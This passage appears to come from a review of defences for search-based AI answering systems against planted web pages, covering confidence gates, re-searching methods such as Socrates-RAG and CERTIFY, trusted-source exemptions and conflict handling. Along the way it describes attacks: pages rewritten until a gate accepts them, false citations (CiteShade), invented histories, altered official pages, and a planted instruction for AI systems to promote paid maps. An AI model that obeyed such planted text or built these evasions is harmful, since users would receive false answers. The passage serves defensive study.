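| Clean | 1,251 | 0.7% | 1,091 | 0.2% |
| False conclusion | 924 | 75.3% | 484 | 95.9% |
| False interpretation | 700 | 83.7% | 350 | 90.6% |

On pages with a false conclusion, the stricter threshold reduced wrong decisions from 696 to 464, but it also reduced correct decisions from 228 to 20. A confidence of 0.95 should mean at most a 5% chance of error, so the cost rule would let all the remaining decisions through at four-to-one costs, although nearly all of them were wrong.

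These tasks differ from answering questions from retrieved pages because they require arithmetic, which *JEV-as-a-Judge* found to be a weakness of Jev, and place one outsider's comment beside reliable data. False conclusions were more effective when the calculations were harder. But false interpretations worked best on the easiest tasks, because the models calculated correctly from the false values. Attacks on simple factual questions could therefore succeed too.

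Telling the models to ignore outside information helped a great deal. Jev 1.13's calibration error fell to 3.7% on false conclusions and 2.2% on false interpretations, close to its error on clean pages. Luna Decisions improved much less, with an error of 34.8% on false conclusions. A system that answers from the web mostly can't use this defence, because nearly everything it reads comes from outsiders. A milder instruction to weigh outside claims against the original data made three of the four models more vulnerable to false interpretations.

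Brief reasoning also helped. On 48 of the tasks, the researchers compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, which uses the same underlying model but can reason before it answers. Under the milder instruction, accuracy on poisoned pages rose from 38.5% to 95.8%, with fewer than 30 reasoning tokens on average. Average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds, which removes much of the speed advantage of typed decision models. Reasoning worked here because the page contained the numbers needed to check the claim. It would probably help less with the wrong-city page, which gives the model nothing to recalculate.

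Conformal guarantees don't solve this problem either, although an attacker cannot break all of them. Adding a planted page does not by itself break the guarantee for supporting passages, because the system scores each passage separately. But Jenkins and Cardei's guarantee applies only when a supporting passage is available, so it fails if planted pages push the agency's page out of the search results. It also places no limit on planted pages. The wrong-city page does support the claim that the agency is in Westholt, so it belongs in the supporting set for that claim.

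An operator could instead calibrate a gate on known attacks to limit the share that get through. This requires new attacks to be exchangeable with the old ones, and an attacker who rewrites a page until the gate accepts it deliberately breaks that condition. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's rewriting test, all 200 attack pages ended up below the gate's stricter threshold.

A false-block budget is safer in this respect, but it covers only questions like those used to set it. If all of those questions were clean, the budget doesn't limit how often the gate blocks a trusted answer after an attacker adds a page that contradicts it.

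### Fixing the threshold before the test

None of these studies set a threshold in advance and then measured both blocked answers and successful attacks on new cases. A test that did so could settle much of the dispute. The researchers would first state how serious they consider each kind of error, then choose the threshold using clean questions and known attacks, and publish it. Another team would then write new attacks, including plain falsehoods, and could query the gate and revise their pages.

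Each test question would have a trusted page that directly states the answer, and the gate would judge it in three conditions:

- The trusted page appears with ordinary search results and no planted page.
- The same pages appear with a planted page added.
- The planted page replaces the trusted page.

The first condition would measure the false-block rate on clean questions. The second would measure how often an attack leads to a false answer and how often it makes the gate block the true answer. In the third, the gate should block the answer because no trustworthy evidence supports it. Using the same questions in all three conditions would prevent a gate from scoring well merely because the attacked questions were easier to recognise.

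The test would need many questions. A gate with a true false-block rate of 2% would usually block between 11 and 29 of 1,000 clean questions, so a smaller test could easily make a bad threshold look good. The researchers should also calculate the total loss for several possible shares of attacked questions, since the real share is unknown.

If the false-block rate stayed within its budget and the gate still stopped the new attacks at the expected rate, the case for calibration would be strong. If the false-block rate stayed within budget on clean questions but the gate let the new attacks through, calibration would have limited the harm to ordinary users but provided little protection. If the gate blocked many trusted answers only when a planted page was present, attackers could still use it to suppress correct answers, even if its scores had been well calibrated before the attack.

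## What should the system do when the gate is unsure?

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the system can only answer from the pages it has or abstain. When the agency's own page gives Eastmere and another page gives Westholt, other designs could look for more evidence, rely on a source the system has reason to trust, or report both claims. Each of these can recover answers that abstaining would lose, but each also gives an attacker a new way to attack. MIRAGE falls back on the model's own knowledge, which helps only when the model can already answer correctly without the pages.

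### Searching for the fact that would settle it

Repeating the same search is unlikely to resolve a conflict. Attackers write planted pages to match the question, so asking it again tends to return more of them. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) proposes searching instead for a premise, a fact that would show which answer is right. Xiao's Verify-Before-Abstain rule has a similar aim, but an agent uses it to check a warning rather than to choose between two answers.

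Suppose the agency's page mentions that the Mapping Act fixed the location of its headquarters. Socrates-RAG would work roughly like this:

1. The model lists the competing answers, Eastmere and Westholt, and what would have to be true for each.
2. It picks an unresolved premise that would separate them, here what the Act says, and writes a query using distinctive details such as the Act's name.
3. It adds the results to its evidence and may search once more. If the Act refers to a public register for the address, the second query looks for the register.
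4. It answers with citations if the evidence now supports only one answer. Otherwise it abstains.

Before the system gives an answer, a fixed rule checks that the cited pages contain either an official record with the answer or one record that leads to another. A single record can be enough, so the rule doesn't block an answer just because no second page repeats it.

The method has a guarantee, which depends on three conditions. The collection must contain records that settle the question, the model must be able to reach them within its search budget by resolving premises, and repeating the question must fail to find them. If the system also answers correctly whenever it has those records and abstains whenever it doesn't, it gets every such question right, while a system that repeats the question gets none right. This follows almost directly from the conditions, so the practical issue is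 how often they hold. The advantage over any other way of searching is:

advantage = α × (p_premise − p_other)

Here α is the chance of a correct answer once the system has the decisive records, and each p is the chance that a search method finds them.

Zhao and colleagues built 48 fictional cases in which the first pages all supported the same false answer and an official record elsewhere in the collection gave the true one. They compared Socrates-RAG with the same model writing ordinary search queries. Each method could run two searches and read three results per search. Socrates-RAG gave 45 correct answers and no wrong ones, while the model with ordinary queries gave 38 correct answers and one wrong one. For each method, the number of correct answers matched the number of cases in which it found the decisive records, so α was effectively 1. The advantage of Socrates-RAG was therefore 45/48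 − 38/48, or about 15 percentage points.

All of that gain came from cases that needed two searches in sequence, where Socrates-RAG solved 21 of 24 and ordinary queries solved 14. Both solved all 24 cases that needed only one search. A sensible ordinary query may therefore do just as well for something as simple as an agency's address. Socrates-RAG also generated nearly twice as much text and took 60% longer.

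The researchers also gave the first pages to two defences that do not search again. RobustRAG answered wrongly in all 48 cases, while TrustRAG answered wrongly in 24 and abstained in the rest. Neither could answer correctly because the pages did not contain the true answer. This strongly supports searching again when the evidence is poor.

It is less clear how well the method would work on the open web. In the test, a decisive record always existed, and the planted pages were copies of one false story, not attacks designed to defeat this method. The final rule also identifies an official record by its text, so an attacker might satisfy it with a convincing fake register entry.

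### Knowing when the search has found enough

A system that can keep searching needs a rule for stopping. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, present CERTIFY, which lists the facts an answer requires before it looks for them. For the question "Where was the director of the Varn Mapping Agency born?", the list would be:

- Who is the director of the agency?
- Where was that person born?

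CERTIFY searches for one fact at a time, and a language model checks whether each passage states it. Many false matches come from pages about something with a similar name, so the system accepts a match only if the page's title names the right subject or a second check by the model confirms it.

A program then works out whether the accepted facts lead to an answer. It starts with the set S of facts that the passages state and repeatedly applies:

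X_next = S ∪ {h(r) : Req(r) ⊆ X}

Here X is the set of facts established so far, Req(r) is the set of facts that reasoning step r needs, and h(r) is the fact that the step yields. For example, a step that decides which of two agencies is older needs both founding dates. When the program can add no more facts to X, the system answers if X contains the final answer. Otherwise it abstains and names the missing fact.

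The main test paired each answerable question with an unanswerable version, made by deleting a necessary fact from the collection. Zhang and Sun also deleted other passages that stated the same fact, and they excluded questions that the models could answer from memory. The table compares CERTIFY with S2G-RAG, which asks a language model after each search whether the evidence is sufficient, and Search-R1, a model trained to search and answer. The questions come from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions each require several facts to answer.

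| System | 2Wiki: answerable questions answered correctly | 2Wiki: unanswerable twins answered | MuSiQue: answerable questions answered correctly | MuSiQue: unanswerable twins answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY | 65.6% | 8.2% | 28.4% | 7.6% |
| S2G-RAG | 40.0% | 22.5% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| Search-R1 | 66.7% | 90.4% | 45.7% | 81.5% |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, CERTIFY answered nearly as many questions correctly as Search-R1 and avoided most of Search-R1's unsupported answers. On MuSiQue, it lost many more correct answers, partly because its searches found all the necessary passages for only 53% of the questions. If a wrong answer and a needless abstention count equally, CERTIFY does better than Search-R1 once about 1% of questions are unanswerable on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 19% on MuSiQue.

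Search-R1 did about as well as CERTIFY without an explicit list when its answers were kept only if Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the evidence sufficient. But CERTIFY's abstentions are more useful because the user can see what is missing. In the cases the study could check, CERTIFY identified the deleted fact 88% of the time, compared with 48% for a random choice from the list. It also needs 17 to 22 model calls per question, while Search-R1 needs four.

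CERTIFY shows that the pages state every required fact, not that the facts are true. The main test removed true facts but did not plant false ones. In the configuration tested, the system does not abstain when it finds competing answers. It chooses the answer stated by the most accepted passages and breaks ties in favor of the one found first. If one page supported Eastmere and one planted page supported Westholt, the system would choose the answer from whichever page the search returned first. A second planted page would make it choose Westholt.

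More searching can also make a model less likely to abstain. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. In a test of o4-mini, accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while abstention kept getting worse.

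The search results strongly affected whether models abstained on unanswerable questions. Six models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when all the relevant results seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated that there was no answer. Pages indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the searches returned, since people rarely publish pages about what nobody knows.

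Nobody had planted the misleading pages in that study, but a planted page would also seem to support an answer, so searching again could turn a justified abstention into a false answer. Prompts that encouraged abstention raised abstention from 50% to between 60% and 63% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points.

### Letting a trusted source answer alone

The system often doesn't need to search for more evidence when the agency's own page is already among the results. The agency should know its own address, and a second page repeating it adds little. A gate could therefore waive the agreement requirement for such a page. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between authorised sources and all others.

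One way to write the rule is that the system may answer question q from passage p alone if:

trusted(p, q) and direct(p, q) and not disputed(p, q)

- **trusted:** The operator listed the passage's author in advance as an authority on this subject, and the system recorded who wrote the passage when it fetched the page.
- **direct:** The passage states an answer outright.
- **disputed:** Another trusted passage gives a different answer.

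The exemption covers only facts, not instructions. One model copies the fact and its source out of the passage, and a second model, which receives only that copy, writes the answer. If the agency's page contained an instruction for AI systems to promote its paid maps, the second model would not receive it. The first model still would, so the system should also check that the copied city appears in the passage.

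For the question about the agency's headquarters, the rule gives these results:

| Page | Trusted on this subject? | States an answer? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own page | Yes | Eastmere | Answers alone |
| Irrelevant page | No | No | None |
| Background page | No | No | None |
| Wrong-city page | No | Westholt | Cannot block the answer |
| Instruction page | No | No | None |

The system answers "Eastmere" and cites the agency. The wrong-city page no longer forces it to abstain, as it did under SURE-RAG's rule, and the system no longer needs a second document. When no trusted passage answers the question, the system falls back on the ordinary gate, so it can still use pages by unknown authors.

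The answer must come from the trusted passage itself, because a citation can be wrong. *CiteShade* (2026) describes an attack in which someone who controls one source makes the system give a false answer and cite a different, trusted source for it. In its benchmark, the falsely cited source supported the correct answer. If the model read all five pages together, it might write "Westholt" and cite the agency, and the exemption would then treat the attacker's answer as the agency's.

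The rule fails if the agency's website is compromised. An attacker who changed Eastmere to Westholt there would meet every condition, and the system would answer Westholt no matter how many other pages were correct. A gate that required agreement between pages might abstain instead. The same problem arises without an attacker if the agency moves and forgets to update its page.

User comments give an attacker an easier route if the system trusts the agency's whole domain. If the search returns both the agency's own text and a visitor's comment naming Westholt, two "trusted" passages conflict and the exemption no longer applies. The ordinary gate may then abstain, so one comment could be enough to block the answer. If the search returns only the passage with the comment, the system answers "Westholt". Recording the author of each passage would prevent both failures, but many web pages don't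 show clearly where the owner's text ends and a visitor's begins.

Whether the exemption is worth the risk depends on how often trusted pages are wrong. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as withholding a correct one, the limit on the chance of error is 20%, which most official addresses would easily meet. For something like a payment account number, where the limit might be 1%, asking for a second trusted source seems sensible.

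The rule also helps only with subjects on the operator's list. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the same trade-off for whole collections. A service can trust sources it has selected, but they cannot cover every question. The open web covers almost any subject with material of uneven quality.

No published study appears to have tested this exemption. The closest evidence is from Wang and colleagues, who tested whether authorised updates get through their gate, but they used records with labelled entries instead of web pages. Socrates-RAG also lets one official record settle an answer, but it classifies a record as official based on its text, not on who published it.

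### Keeping both claims

When no trusted source settles a conflict, the system can keep both claims and tell the user how they differ. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *EvoTrustRAG* by asking why the pages disagree. Their example is a drug whose recommended dose is 50 mg in a 2015 guideline and 100 mg in one from 2026. Both may be correct for their time, so deleting either would lose information.

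The system treats a conflict in one of three ways:

- If the pages show that the fact changed, it keeps both claims and marks the older one as historical.
- If the support for one claim looks manufactured, it moves that claim out of the main evidence but keeps a record of it.
- If neither explanation is clear, it gives the model both claims with a note that the conflict is unresolved. A final check rejects any answer that silently picks a side.

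The score for a real change is:

S_change = τ × g

Here τ measures how clearly the text places one claim earlier than the other, and g measures how well it connects the change to a specific event, such as a revised guideline. Each claim also has a separate score, which rises when the passages supporting it give nearly the same reasons or clash with related facts. The conflict stays unresolved unless one explanation scores at least 0.75 and leads the next by at least 0.25.

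In tests with a small Qwen model, EvoTrustRAG removed evidence it should have kept on 5.9% of questions, compared with 8.1% for FaithfulRAG, the best of the other methods on this measure. But it answered only 82.7% of questions, compared with 89.8% for FaithfulRAG, so it still abstained on some questions even though it could keep both claims. When Nie and colleagues removed the "unresolved" option and forced a choice, the rate of wrongly removed evidence doubled to 12.1% and attack success rose from 12.8% to 15.9%.

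An attacker can exploit the method by inventing a history. Suppose the wrong-city page says that the agency moved from Eastmere to Westholt in March 2026 under a named reorganisation plan. If τ is 1 and g is 0.75, the change scores 0.75, which is enough if no other explanation scores above 0.5. The system would then present Westholt as the current location and Eastmere as the old one. The strongest attack tested combined invented events with supporting details and wording aimed at the scoring rules, and the attacker's answer appeared 23.1% of the time.

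EvoTrustRAG has no information about who published a page, which makes a false announcement hard to tell from a real one. Adding that information would be a natural improvement. In the experiment with debating agents, passing on all the competing claims improved the answers considerably, but those agents could also see where each claim came from. Users can probably choose correctly if they read that "the agency gives Eastmere, while an unsigned page gives Westholt", but they have little basis for choosing if they read only that sources disagree.

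### Telling the model how far to trust the pages

An operator can also keep the doubtful pages and change the prompt. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edited one statement in a passage to support a false answer, then gave the passage to 15 systems under two instructions. The strict instruction was to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The soft one was for the systems to prefer their own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

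They measured how often the edited passage replaced an answer the system had originally got right:

misleading rate = questions on which the system switches to the false answer ÷ questions it answers correctly without documents

These are the averages for TriviaQA:

| Systems | Misleading rate, strict instruction | Misleading rate, soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial and other large models | 21.9% | 9.8% |
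| Four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four agents trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Across three question sets, the soft instruction lowered the rate by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. On TriviaQA, it made almost no difference to average accuracy with unedited documents. A separate test of two small models found no clear evidence that the strict instruction helped them correct their original wrong answers. The soft instruction therefore seems better for well-known facts.

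However, the soft instruction helps least where a relation gate is most needed. The misleading rate excludes every question the system could not answer without documents. If a model has no information about the Varn Mapping Agency, it has nothing to prefer over the wrong-city page, so the instruction would not protect it. If the model had learned an address from before the agency moved, the instruction might make it reject the correct new one. The search agents, which most resemble systems that answer from the web, still switched to the false answer more than a third of the time.

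A gate could set the instruction for each page, so that the model follows trusted passages and checks the others against what it learned in training. Zhou and colleagues compared only two fixed instructions, so we don't know whether models would apply the right instruction to each passage.

### Measurements for choosing a response

To compare these responses, an operator can collect questions on which the gate is unsure and try each response on all of them. Compared with always abstaining, the net gain is:

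net gain = R × C_block − W × C_false

Here R is the number of correct answers the response recovers and W is the number of false ones it introduces. If a false answer is four times as bad as a blocked correct one, the response must recover more than four correct answers for each false one to be better than abstaining. In the Socrates-RAG test, premise-directed searching would gain 45 and ordinary queries would gain 38 − 4 = 34, so both are clearly better than abstaining, at least when a decisive record always exists.

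The same calculation is much less favourable to CERTIFY. At the published rates for 2WikiMultiHopQA, it would give about 66 correct answers and 23 wrong or unsupported ones for every 100 answerable questions and their 100 unanswerable twins. The net gain is 66 − 4 × 23 = −26, so abstaining on everything would be better. The net gain would be slightly positive if every question were answerable, and zero if about 16% were unanswerable. An operator therefore needs to know what share of the doubtful questions have an answer the system could find.

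The net gain should be measured separately for each reason the gate was unsure, because a response that works for missing evidence may fail for a conflict. Some responses also need measurements of their own:

- **Searching again:** how often a decisive record exists, how often the search finds it, and how often the system still abstains when there is none.
- **Exempting trusted sources:** how many doubtful questions a trusted page answers, and how often such pages are wrong, out of date or mixed with text by visitors.
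- **Keeping both claims:** how often users come away with the true one. The EvoTrustRAG tests scored the model's answers and did not study readers.
- **Changing the instruction:** how often the model knows the answer without documents, and how it handles facts that changed after its training.

The attacks in such a comparison should target the response itself. Premise-directed searching should be tested against forged official records, and the exemption against comments on trusted sites and altered official pages.
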